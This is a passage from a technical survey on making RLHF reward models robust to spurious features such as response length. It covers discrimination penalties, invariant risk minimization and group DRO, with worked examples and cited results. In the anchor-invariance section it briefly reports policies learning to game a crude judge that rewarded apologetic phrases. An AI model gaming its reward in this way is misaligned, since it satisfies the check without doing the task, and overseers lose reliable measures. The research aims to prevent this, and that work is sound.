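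For the discrimination experiment, Wang and colleagues selected 35,567 Anthropic-HH records that contained demographic keywords. They defined 60 bins from four age groups, three gender categories and five racial categories. They then tested the policies on Discrim-eval, a set of questions about 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. Its explicit questions state the person's age, race and gender. Its implicit questions state the age but suggest race and gender through a name, such as Wei Li or Carlos Reyes.

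The scores are coefficients from a statistical model of how these attributes affect the decisions, so lower means less discrimination:

| Model | Explicit, average | Implicit, gender | Implicit, race | Implicit, age | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
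| Marginal penalty | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |

The overall average fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the marginal one. Almost all of the improvement came from the implicit questions, and much of it from age, which those questions state openly. For race, which the model had to infer from a name, the marginal penalty reduced the score only from 0.230 to 0.213. The conditional penalty made the gender score worse. On explicit questions, the penalties roughly undid an increase that ordinary reward training had caused.

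The researchers also had a GPT-4 model compare the policies' answers to 1,000 ordinary queries, and the penalties had little effect on quality. This check matters because Discrim-eval measures only whether decisions differ between groups, so a model that answered yes to every question would get a perfect score.

It is unclear why the penalty should reduce discrimination. If an attribute belongs to the prompt, the reward model can lower the penalty by adding a separate constant to each group's rewards, which doesn't affect the policy. The groups also contain different questions. Prompts about toddlers and prompts about retired men probably differ in much more than age, and fairness doesn't require their answers to get the same distribution of rewards.

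Matched prompts avoid the second problem. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) presents a method that equalizes expected rewards between two versions of a prompt that differ in demographic information. The method changes the rewards during reinforcement learning instead of adding an MMD penalty to the reward model. The researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts from four public collections and labeled each pair by whether the demographic information affects what a correct response requires. The label matters because a patient's age, for instance, can change the right medical advice. They found that the method made responses more invariant while preserving their quality.

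## Invariant risk minimization across datasets and annotators

In invariant risk minimization (IRM), the developer divides the data into environments, and training favors features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. Unlike an MMD penalty, IRM doesn't require the developer to name or measure the unwanted feature.

### The objective and its practical form

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, training solves

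minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment.

For squared error and log loss, the constraint means that the average label given the features must be the same in every environment.

One example in "Invariant Risk Minimization" has three variables. X₁ affects Y, which equals X₁ plus noise, and Y affects X₂, which equals Y plus a little more noise. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear rule for predicting Y puts weights of 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Because these weights change, the rule violates IRM's constraint that the same weights be best in every environment. The best rule that uses X₁ alone has a weight of exactly 1 in both environments, so IRM keeps X₁ and discards X₂, although X₂ predicts Y better in both. Discarding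 X₂ helps in a new environment where something else sets X₂, because a rule that relies on X₂ can then be wrong by any amount.

The constraint is hard to enforce, since every environment adds an optimization problem inside the main one. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and lets Φ produce the prediction itself. It then penalizes the slope of the loss with respect to a scale factor w:

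minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

If the slope is zero in an environment, multiplying all the predictions by some other number would not lower the loss there.

### The penalty for pairwise comparisons

For a reward model, let d = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) be the margin by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. Multiplying every reward by w changes the loss on a pair to −log σ(wd), whose derivative with respect to w is −d σ(−wd). Setting w = 1 and averaging over the environment gives

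slope in e = −Eₑ[d σ(−d)], and penalty in e = (Eₑ[d σ(−d)])².

A larger scale lowers the loss on pairs that the model ranks correctly, which have positive margins, and raises it on pairs that it ranks wrongly. Suppose every pair has a reward gap of size g, and the response with the higher reward wins a fraction p of the time. The slope is then −g(p − σ(g)), which is zero when p = σ(g). So the penalty requires the reward model to be neither overconfident nor underconfident on average in any environment. If a gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of winning on one website, it should correspond to 88% on the others too.

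Shifting all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the margin, so it can't alter this penalty as it can the marginal MMD penalty.

The two imaginary websites from earlier illustrate the penalty. The accurate answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs on one site and 50% on the other, and annotators on both sites choose the accurate answer 90% of the time. Suppose the network identifies the accurate answer 75% of the time. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both sites gives a reward of 0.83 for seeming accurate and 0.29 for being longer. The invariant reward gives 0.85 for seeming accurate and 0 for being longer, and its penalty is zero on both sites. The only other reward of this form with zero penalty gives every answer the same score.

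However, the penalty on the biased reward, summed over the two sites, is only about 0.0003, while the biased reward's loss is 0.017 lower than the invariant reward's. The invariant reward therefore has the lower total only when λ exceeds about 56.

Such small numbers are also hard to estimate. With 64 comparisons from each site in a minibatch, squaring the average slope gives the invariant reward a total penalty of about 0.005 from sampling noise alone, which is 15 times the true penalty on the biased reward. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this upward bias by computing the slope on two independent minibatches and multiplying the results, which gives an estimate that is right on average but still noisy.

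### Annotator pools that differ only in noise

The main difficulty for preference data arises even without a spurious feature. Suppose a careful pool and a hurried pool of annotators share a true reward r. If one of two answers is better by Δ, careful annotators choose it with probability σ(2Δ) and hurried ones with probability σ(0.5Δ). When Δ = 1, these probabilities are 88% and 62%.

The best scale for r is 2 in the careful pool and 0.5 in the hurried one. Rescaling r can't make these scales equal. Doubling it, for example, changes them to 1 and 0.25. The true reward therefore violates the IRM constraint, even though the two pools agree completely about which answers are better.

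Suppose one answer in every pair is better by 1. Ordinary training on both pools gives the better answer a reward 1.11 higher than the other's. The IRMv1 penalty on this reward is 0.041, more than 130 times the penalty on the length bias in the previous example. Setting λ to 56 shrinks the gap between the two answers to about 0.03.

Shrinkage alone would do little harm, because the ranking of answers stays the same and the developer can compensate by lowering β when training the policy. It does harm when the penalty does not also shrink the reward for some other feature. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 63% of the careful pool's pairs and 91% of the hurried pool's pairs. The longer answer then wins 60% of comparisons in both pools. A reward of 0.41 for length and nothing for quality incurs no penalty, while the true reward incurs a large one.

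Arjovsky and colleagues require the average label, given its causes, to stay the same across environments, but they let the variance around that average change. This condition suits numerical labels better than choices. Extra noise in a numerical measurement can leave its average unchanged, but the average of a yes-or-no choice is the probability of choosing yes, which extra noise moves toward 50%.

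Fitting a separate scale for each pool would not fix this, because IRMv1 tests only the scale, and any reward can pass if every pool has its own. A developer could instead estimate the relative noise beforehand, from pairs that both pools have judged repeatedly, and hold the scales fixed during training. The developer could also apply the penalty to the weights on several features and require only their ratios to match. In the example, the careful pool's weights on the different aspects of quality are all four times the hurried pool's, so the ratios are the same, but a preference for length in only one pool would change them.

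### What environments must share and what must vary

Environments have to share the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another, given the features that should matter. This means the same standards and the same amount of noise. They also have to differ in how well the spurious feature predicts the label. Few ways of dividing a preference dataset meet both requirements:

| How the developer divides the data | Same standards and noise? | Does the spurious association vary? |
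|---|---|---|
| At random | Yes | No |
| By which language models wrote the answers, with the same annotators | Probably | Probably |
| By annotator pool, with the same pairs | Often not | Only if the pools differ in their taste for the feature |
| By whether the longer answer won | No | Yes |

Arjovsky and colleagues warn about dividing data at random or by an arbitrary variable. Random subsets follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't reveal which associations are stable. Dividing by an arbitrary variable can make a stable association look unstable. For example, on the first imaginary website, the accurate answer won in 95% of the comparisons that the longer answer won and in 79% of the rest. If a developer treated these two groups as environments, IRM would penalize a reward for accuracy, even though the same annotators made all the choices by the same standards.

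The best way to create environments for IRM seems to be to keep the same annotators and vary the models that write the answers. This varies the correlation between length and accuracy without changing how people judge the answers, but it doesn't correct a preference for length that the annotators share. Pools of annotators can also differ in what they value, and IRM would treat that difference as instability whether or not it is a bias.

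### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and diverse enough. For inputs with d dimensions and a representation of rank r, the theorem requires about d − r + d/r training environments. If it applied to a reward computed from Llama 3 8B's 4,096-dimensional representation, with r = 1, it would require about 8,191. Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in practice. In their synthetic experiments with three environments, IRM usually estimated the weights orders of magnitude more accurately than ordinary training did.

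Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a lower threshold for classification, but they also proved that IRM fails below it. In their model, each input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. They assume unlimited data from each environment. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, then under mild conditions:

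- With more environments than environmental features, every nontrivial linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the environmental features.
- With the same number or fewer, some solution uses environmental features, satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor. IRM therefore prefers it.

IRM can keep spurious features when a combination of them is stable across the training sites. Suppose that on one website, the winning answer exceeds the losing one on average by 0.6 standard deviations in length and 0.2 in its use of bold type, while on another site the figures are 0.2 and 0.6. Each difference varies between the sites, but their sum is 0.8 on both. If the two features vary independently around these averages, the same weight on the sum is best on both sites, so IRM keeps it. A third site where both figures were 0.5 would show that the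 sum is not stable, because it would be 1.0 there.

This objection is serious for reward models because a developer may have only three or four datasets that share annotation standards, while there are at least six possible spurious features: length, bold type, lists, stock phrases, confident tone and agreement with the user.

Rosenfeld and colleagues have a more troubling result for nonlinear models. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and all features everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can match the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million training examples, so its penalty is almost zero. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained predictor. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly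 enough, the predictor is wrong more than 95% of the time.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but does not show that training would find it. The weakness it identifies still matters for RLHF, because policy training searches for responses with high rewards, which can be quite unlike those in the preference data. A guarantee that holds only near the training environments gives little protection against reward errors on such responses.

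Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, are more favorable to IRM, but only under certain conditions. If the average label given the whole input is the same in every environment, IRM and ordinary training reach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. IRM has an advantage when a confounder links a feature to the label or when the label causes the feature. For the linear and polynomial models they study, ordinary training then remains biased even with unlimited data, while IRM gets close to the right answer. The number of environments has to grow in proportion to nᵖ, where n is the number of input dimensions and p is the degree of the polynomial. For 100 dimensions and a quadratic relationship, nᵖ is already 10,000. (They later corrected an error in the proof for the linear case and report that their main findings did not change.)

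They tested these predictions on images of digits colored red or green, where the association between color and label reversed at test time. When they created the association by selecting which images to include, with the label still determined by the digit, neither ordinary training nor IRM had a clear advantage. When a confounder created it, IRM reduced the error rate from 70% to 45%, a large improvement but only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

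Preference data can fall on either side of this division. If annotators apply the same standards everywhere, the full text predicts their choices equally well everywhere, so a network that extracted all the relevant information from the text would gain nothing from IRM. In the example with two websites, IRM helps only because the network's estimate of accuracy is wrong a quarter of the time. IRM therefore becomes less useful as the reward model gets better at judging content.

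### Problems with the penalty and attempts to repair it

Some failures come from IRMv1 rather than the original IRM objective. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRMv1 can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems and can generalize worse than ordinary training. It attributes these failures to the gap between testing only linear classifiers and testing all classifiers. Even when IRM captures the right invariance, it can produce a suboptimal predictor because the loss can differ between environments.

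The IRMv1 penalty can also fail when a model fits its training data too well. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) notes that the penalty can't distinguish between solutions with zero loss and that it approaches zero as margins grow. Under the pairwise formula, a reward model that ranks every training pair correctly with a margin of 2 has a penalty of 0.057. The penalty falls to 0.001 at a margin of 5 and to 0.0000002 at a margin of 10. A large network that memorizes its comparisons can therefore satisfy the penalty with any features. Stopping early reduces this risk, and some developers already train reward models for only one pass through the data.

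Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, recast the problem as a game whose equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, even for nonlinear models.
- *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) replaces the IRMv1 penalty with a meta-learning method, after finding cases where the penalty was close to zero but the predictions were not invariant.
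- *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) adds a second criterion to filter out spurious features that happen to look invariant.

The game appeared before Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper and addresses a different problem. It gives a better way to find predictors that are invariant across the training environments, but it doesn't rule out the sum of length and bold type, which is already invariant across two websites. A second criterion is a more direct response because it is meant to distinguish between features that all pass the first test, though it still needs some assumption about how real and spurious features differ. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their theorems to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalizes differences in loss between environments.

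### Rewards learned from several experts

There is little evidence on IRM for language-model reward models. The three most relevant experiments apply related ideas to simulated robots or to policy training. None adds the pairwise penalty to a reward model trained on human comparisons.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) is the closest in method. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of from comparisons. It treats each expert as an environment, assumes that all the experts share a goal but differ in their preferences, and adds an IRMv1 penalty to the reward's training objective.

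In a small grid world, groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, and some routes were much more common than others. The reward learned without the penalty overfitted the routes in the data, while the reward learned with it reflected the shared goal more closely.

They then learned rewards for five simulated robots and trained new policies on those rewards after changing the robots' physical properties. In one test they changed the robots' body mass and compared the IRM penalty with no penalty and with a standard smoothness penalty, using three learning algorithms. The IRM penalty gave the highest average performance in 14 of the 15 combinations of robot and algorithm. Some gains were large; with one algorithm, a walking robot scored −3 without a penalty, 3,388 with the smoothness penalty and 4,163 with the IRM penalty. Other differences were much smaller than the variation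 between runs.

These results show that an IRM penalty can improve a learned reward, but they are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the penalty strength separately for each task and reported the best-performing values. Also, the robots' "experts" were pretrained policies with random noise added to their actions, and human annotators are likely to differ in more complicated ways.

### Groups inferred during policy training

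*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies invariant learning to a language model's policy and leaves the reward model unchanged. The method doesn't need labeled environments because a classifier sorts responses into two groups during policy training, so as to maximize the difference in average return (total reward) between them. The policy then learns to achieve high returns while keeping that difference small. The method also adapts the KL penalty to constrain the policy more on the group where it already does well.

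They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic-HH dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with one from PPO with an ordinary KL penalty. They also tested group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains for the worst-performing group, using the groups that their own classifier had inferred. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against PPO:

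| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group penalty and adaptive KL | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Group penalty only | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive KL only | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Group DRO | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |

The full method beat group DRO on all three tasks, but part of its lead may come from the adaptive KL penalty. The group penalty alone did better than group DRO on helpfulness and summaries but worse on harmful prompts. When the penalty was 100 times its chosen strength, the full method lost to PPO more often than it won on harmful prompts and summaries.

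This method probably does not remove spurious features. If the reward model favors length, a policy can have equal returns in both groups and still write answers that are too long. Comparing returns is also partly arbitrary, because a reward model can add a different offset to the rewards for each prompt. The classifier may separate prompts by these offsets instead of by difficulty. The penalty would then discourage improvement on prompts with high offsets. The experiment is better evidence that balancing performance across groups can stabilize policy training than that it makes rewards invariant.

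### Anchors for safety training

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* that a penalty should not treat all environments alike. Their environments are different ways of presenting the same request, such as a multiple-choice question and an open-ended prompt that disguises a harmful aim. A program can check the multiple-choice answer, but a language model has to judge the open-ended one, and the policy can learn to exploit that judge.

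They start from V-REx, a relative of IRM that penalizes the variance of the average loss across environments. With two environments, the gradient of this penalty is proportional to

(R₁ − R₂) · (∇R₁ − ∇R₂).

If the policy does well on multiple-choice questions and badly on open-ended ones, it can reduce the penalty by improving on the open-ended questions or by getting worse on the multiple-choice ones. Anchor invariance regularization (AIR) instead treats the checkable format as an anchor. It penalizes the squared difference between the loss on each open-ended format and the loss on the anchor, but treats the anchor's loss as a constant when computing the gradient. This removes the direct incentive to do worse on the anchor.

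They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Their strictest measure counts a problem as solved only if the model answers every version of it correctly. "New" problems came from different generation models and procedures from those used for the training data:

| Penalty | Safety, familiar | Safety, new | Moral reasoning, familiar | Moral reasoning, new | Math, familiar | Math, new |
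|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 13.7% | 34.3% | 14.7% | 64.6% | 40.7% |
| V-REx | 35.4% | 8.8% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 60.7% | 42.5% |
| AIR | 84.6% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 47.8% | 63.7% | 61.1% |

V-REx did much worse than no penalty on safety and moral reasoning. It made little difference in mathematics, where programs can check most answers and the environments are about equally reliable. This supports the argument against symmetric penalties. A further test replaced the judge of open-ended answers with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". Both the ordinary policy and the AIR policy learned to satisfy the rule, but according to a stricter judge, only the AIR policy also learned to respond safely.

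IRMv1 penalizes slopes instead of differences in loss, so the same argument doesn't apply directly, but IRMv1 has a similar weakness. When two annotator pools differ in noise, the easiest way to reduce the IRMv1 penalty is to shrink the rewards. In the earlier example, shrinking the reward gap from 1.11 to 0.03 raises the careful pool's average loss from 0.42 to 0.68 but lowers the hurried pool's only from 0.70 to 0.69.

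Using the careful pool as an anchor would not solve that problem. In the earlier example, even the best possible reward for each pool leaves an average loss of 0.37 for careful annotators and 0.66 for hurried ones, because hurried annotators are less predictable. No reward model can close this gap, so an AIR penalty would keep pushing the model to fit the hurried pool better, in effect giving the noisier labels more weight. In safety training, by contrast, a better policy can often close the gap between formats. Before adapting the method to reward models, a developer would have to separate the loss that a better reward could remove from the loss caused by annotator noise.

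## Training for the worst group or the worst distribution

Like IRM, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) compares a reward model's performance across parts of the data, but its goal is simpler: to minimize the loss on the group where it is highest. The model may rely on any feature, including length, as long as it does not perform badly on any group.

### The objective and the weight update

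Let L_g(r) be the average preference loss of reward model r in group g. Group DRO solves

minimize over r: the largest L_g(r) among all the groups.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm that several later methods for preference data adapt. The program keeps a weight q_g for each group, and each training step has two parts:

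1. It multiplies each weight by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one.
2. It updates the model to lower the weighted loss, Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.9, and η = 1. Their weights are multiplied by e^0.2 = 1.22 and e^0.9 = 2.46, so after normalization the second group's weight rises from 0.5 to 2.46/3.68, or about 0.67. If the losses didn't change, a second step would raise it to 0.80. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained only on the worst group at each step, was unstable.

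Training for the worst group takes more data as the number of groups grows. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat group DRO as a game between the model and the group weights. For convex losses and m groups, their method needs on the order of m log(m)/ε² samples to get within ε of the lowest achievable worst-group loss. Going from four groups to eight therefore triples the requirement.

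### Robustness to every nearby distribution

A developer who can't name the groups can instead protect against every distribution within some distance ρ of the training data:

minimize over r: the largest average loss under any distribution D with distance(D, training data) ≤ ρ.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In each minibatch, they find the weights that give the highest loss while staying within a distance ρ of equal weights. With ten comparisons and ρ = 0.2, this moves all the weight from the two comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, which then counts three times as much as before.

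The comparison with the highest loss is often one that the annotator got wrong. In the imaginary dataset, annotators choose the accurate answer 90% of the time, but in the worst distribution at ρ = 0.2 they choose it only 70% of the time. The best reward gap for accuracy then falls from 2.2 to 0.85. At ρ = 0.4, annotators in the worst distribution choose at random, and the best gap is zero. Mandal and colleagues say they aim for robustness to new prompts, but under their formula the labels can shift too.

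Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, set separate limits for shifts in group proportions, prompts and labels. For labels, they let each pair's label flip with probability up to ρ. When the model ranks a pair as the annotator did, the worst case adds ρ times the reward gap to the loss. The loss for that pair is then lowest at a gap of ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.9 for ρ = 0.05, and widening the gap further raises it. Wu, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend label robustness to rankings of several responses.

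### Groups for preference data

Sagawa and colleagues defined each group as a combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature. In one dataset, the label was whether a photograph showed a waterbird or a landbird, and the feature was whether the background was water or land. A model that relied on the background did badly on the few waterbirds on land, so group DRO made the model rely on the bird instead.

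The natural equivalent for length is to put the comparisons that the longer answer won in one group and those that the shorter answer won in the other. This can go badly wrong. In the imaginary dataset, where the accurate answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs, the rewards for length with unlimited data are:

| How often the network reads accuracy correctly | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
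| 50% (pure guessing) | 0.66 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| 95% | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.85 |

Group DRO works well when the network is poor at judging accuracy, but it increasingly penalizes length as the network improves. With a perfect network, ordinary training already ignores length, while group DRO would raise a policy's odds of a short answer over an equally accurate long one by a factor of about 70 (with β = 0.2). This happens because of annotator error. Annotators chose the inaccurate answer in 7 of the 34 comparisons where they chose the shorter one, but in only 3 of the other 66. The ideal reward therefore has a loss of 0.56 in the first group and 0.21 in the second, and the model can reduce the higher loss by favoring short answers. Group DRO has less of this problem on photographs of birds because their labels are mostly right.

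Grouping by whether the *accurate* answer is the longer one avoids this. Group DRO then gives length a reward of zero in every row of the table. But the developer needs a separate judgment of which answer is accurate.

Data sources are easier to use as groups because the developer usually knows where each comparison came from. In the earlier example of two imaginary websites, the accurate answer is longer in 70% of pairs on the first site and 50% on the second, and the network reads accuracy correctly 75% of the time. Group DRO gives length a reward of exactly zero, since any bonus for length would raise the loss on the second site. IRMv1 produced the same reward only with a penalty strength above 56.

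If the figures are 70% and 60%, however, group DRO gives length a reward of 0.29. Length helps predict the label on both sites and in every mixture of them, so using it gives the lowest worst-case loss. IRM would discard length because its usefulness differs between the sites. This is the main difference between group DRO and the invariance methods. Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of the groups it trains on. A new site where the accurate answer is usually the shorter one isn't a mixture of the two, and the bonus for length would do harm there.

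Annotator pools are the third obvious choice, and there the main difficulty is that some pools are noisier than others.

### Memorization

Group DRO can't do much once a network has memorized its training data, because every group's loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with birds, with celebrity faces (where hair color was the label and gender the spurious feature) and with the sentence pairs in which negation words suggest contradiction. They compared long training with training that stopped early. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group:

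| Dataset | Ordinary, long | Group DRO, long | Ordinary, short | Group DRO, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Faces | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO helped only on the bird dataset when training was long, but it helped a great deal on all three datasets when training was short, and average accuracy fell by at most about three points. A strong penalty on the size of the network's weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets, but not on the sentence pairs.

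Small groups are the easiest to memorize, and the smallest bird group had 56 of the 4,795 training photographs. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. In the bird experiment with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. In a comparison with more tuning, this came close to group DRO on birds (88.0% against 91.4%). On sentence pairs, it did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Groups can differ in difficulty as well as size, and equal sampling corrects only for size.

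These networks are small and old, but the finding about memorization probably applies to reward models too. Training for a single pass over the data, as some developers already do, should leave enough loss in each group for the weights to respond to.

### Noisy annotators get the most weight

Suppose that careful annotators agree with the true ranking 95% of the time and hurried annotators 60% of the time. Even the best possible predictions leave an average loss of

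−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.199

for the careful pool and 0.673 for the hurried one. Group DRO treats the difference as a sign that it should work harder on the hurried pool. If one answer in every pair is better by the same amount, training shrinks the reward gap to 0.41, which is the best fit to the hurried annotators. The careful pool's loss rises to 0.53. This is still below 0.673, so the weight on the hurried pool keeps growing toward 100%, although nothing more can be done for that pool.

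As with IRM, shrinkage alone does little harm. The damage is worse when the noisy pool also has a taste for something else. Suppose the hurried annotators ignore accuracy and choose the longer answer 60% of the time, which leaves the same minimum loss of 0.673. Accuracy and length are unrelated in the pairs, the two pools supply equal amounts of data and the network reads accuracy perfectly. The resulting rewards are:

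| Training method | Reward for accuracy | Reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Group DRO | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Group DRO with the hurried pool's weight capped at 60% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Group DRO on excess loss | 1.11 | 0.24 |

Group DRO gives the hurried pool about 95% of the weight, so the reward model almost stops rewarding accuracy. In this example, a developer who used annotator pools as groups to remove a length bias would make the bias much worse.

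The last two rows show proposed corrections. Jian and Yang limit how far the group weights can move from their proportions in the training data, which in effect caps them. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, suggest minimizing a mixture of the average loss and the worst group's loss. In this example, putting 20% of the weight on the worst group's loss is equivalent to the 60% cap.

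Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, address the noise directly. They subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that any model in the class could achieve on that group, and minimize the largest of these excess losses. In one of their examples, the model must estimate two averages with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6. The first quantity is always 0.1, and the second is a coin flip with an average of 0.5. Ordinary DRO picks 0.6, because the coin flip has the larger squared error with either number and 0.6 is closer to its average. But 0.6 has an excess loss of 0.21 on the first quantity, while 0.3 has an excess loss of zero on the first quantity and only 0.03 on the coin flip. Subtracting the minimum loss therefore leads to the better choice, 0.3.

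*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes the usual way to make this correction, which is to first fit a separate model to each group and then subtract that model's loss. But a large network can memorize a small group, which brings its training loss close to zero. Subtracting that loss changes almost nothing, so the noise problem returns. To avoid this, the developer would need to estimate each group's minimum loss on held-out comparisons. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead estimate the minimum losses during training, and prove that the resulting errors stay bounded for convex problems.

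Excess loss isn't always the better target either. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two groups. One model has a loss of 0.5 on the first group and 0.9 on the second, while another has just over 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Most people would choose the second model. But if a third model has zero loss on the first group and fails on the second, the first model has a slightly lower worst excess loss than the second model. For distance-based robustness, however, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) prove in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* that minimizing the worst excess loss attains the best possible rate in linear regression, while minimizing the worst loss can fall well short of it.

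If annotators' errors are random and their rate ε is known, a developer can also correct the labels' effect on the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss − ε · loss with the label flipped] / (1 − 2ε).

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on error-free labels, so the noisy pool no longer has a higher minimum loss. For the hurried pool, ε = 0.4 and the corrected loss is three times the ordinary loss minus twice the flipped one, which greatly magnifies sampling error. The formula also doesn't help with annotators who choose by length, because their errors aren't random.

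### Evidence from reward models

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2B, a small open model, on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The averages over five runs, with standard errors, were:

| Reward model | Hard chat | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
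| Robust, ρ = 0.2 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.4 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| Robust, ρ = 1.0 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The best overall gain is 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors. Reasoning improved more, but hard chat got worse. The collapse at ρ = 0.4 fits the calculation for the imaginary dataset, since a distance that large lets the worst distribution cancel most of the information about quality in the labels. Mandal and colleagues also highlight a gain of 23 points on one set of reasoning problems at ρ = 0.4. That gain comes from a single run, which was probably lucky, because the five-run average for reasoning at that setting is far below the ordinary model's.

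Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, provide the clearest evidence of the problem that worst-group methods are meant to solve. GPT-4 played the part of annotators from two groups with different preferences, and the researchers trained one ordinary reward model on the mixture:

| Majority users per minority user | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
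| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With only twice as many majority users as minority users, the reward model did no better than chance for the minority. Reweighting a single reward model can't fully solve this if the groups want opposite things, so Chakraborty and colleagues train one reward model per group. Their program assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on the users assigned to it, and repeats, so it doesn't need group labels. After four rounds it had sorted all the simulated users correctly, though real annotators are unlikely to fall into two such distinct groups.

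Neither experiment measured whether a reward model relied less on a spurious feature. A robust reward model might score higher on reasoning and still favor padded answers.

### Evidence from policies

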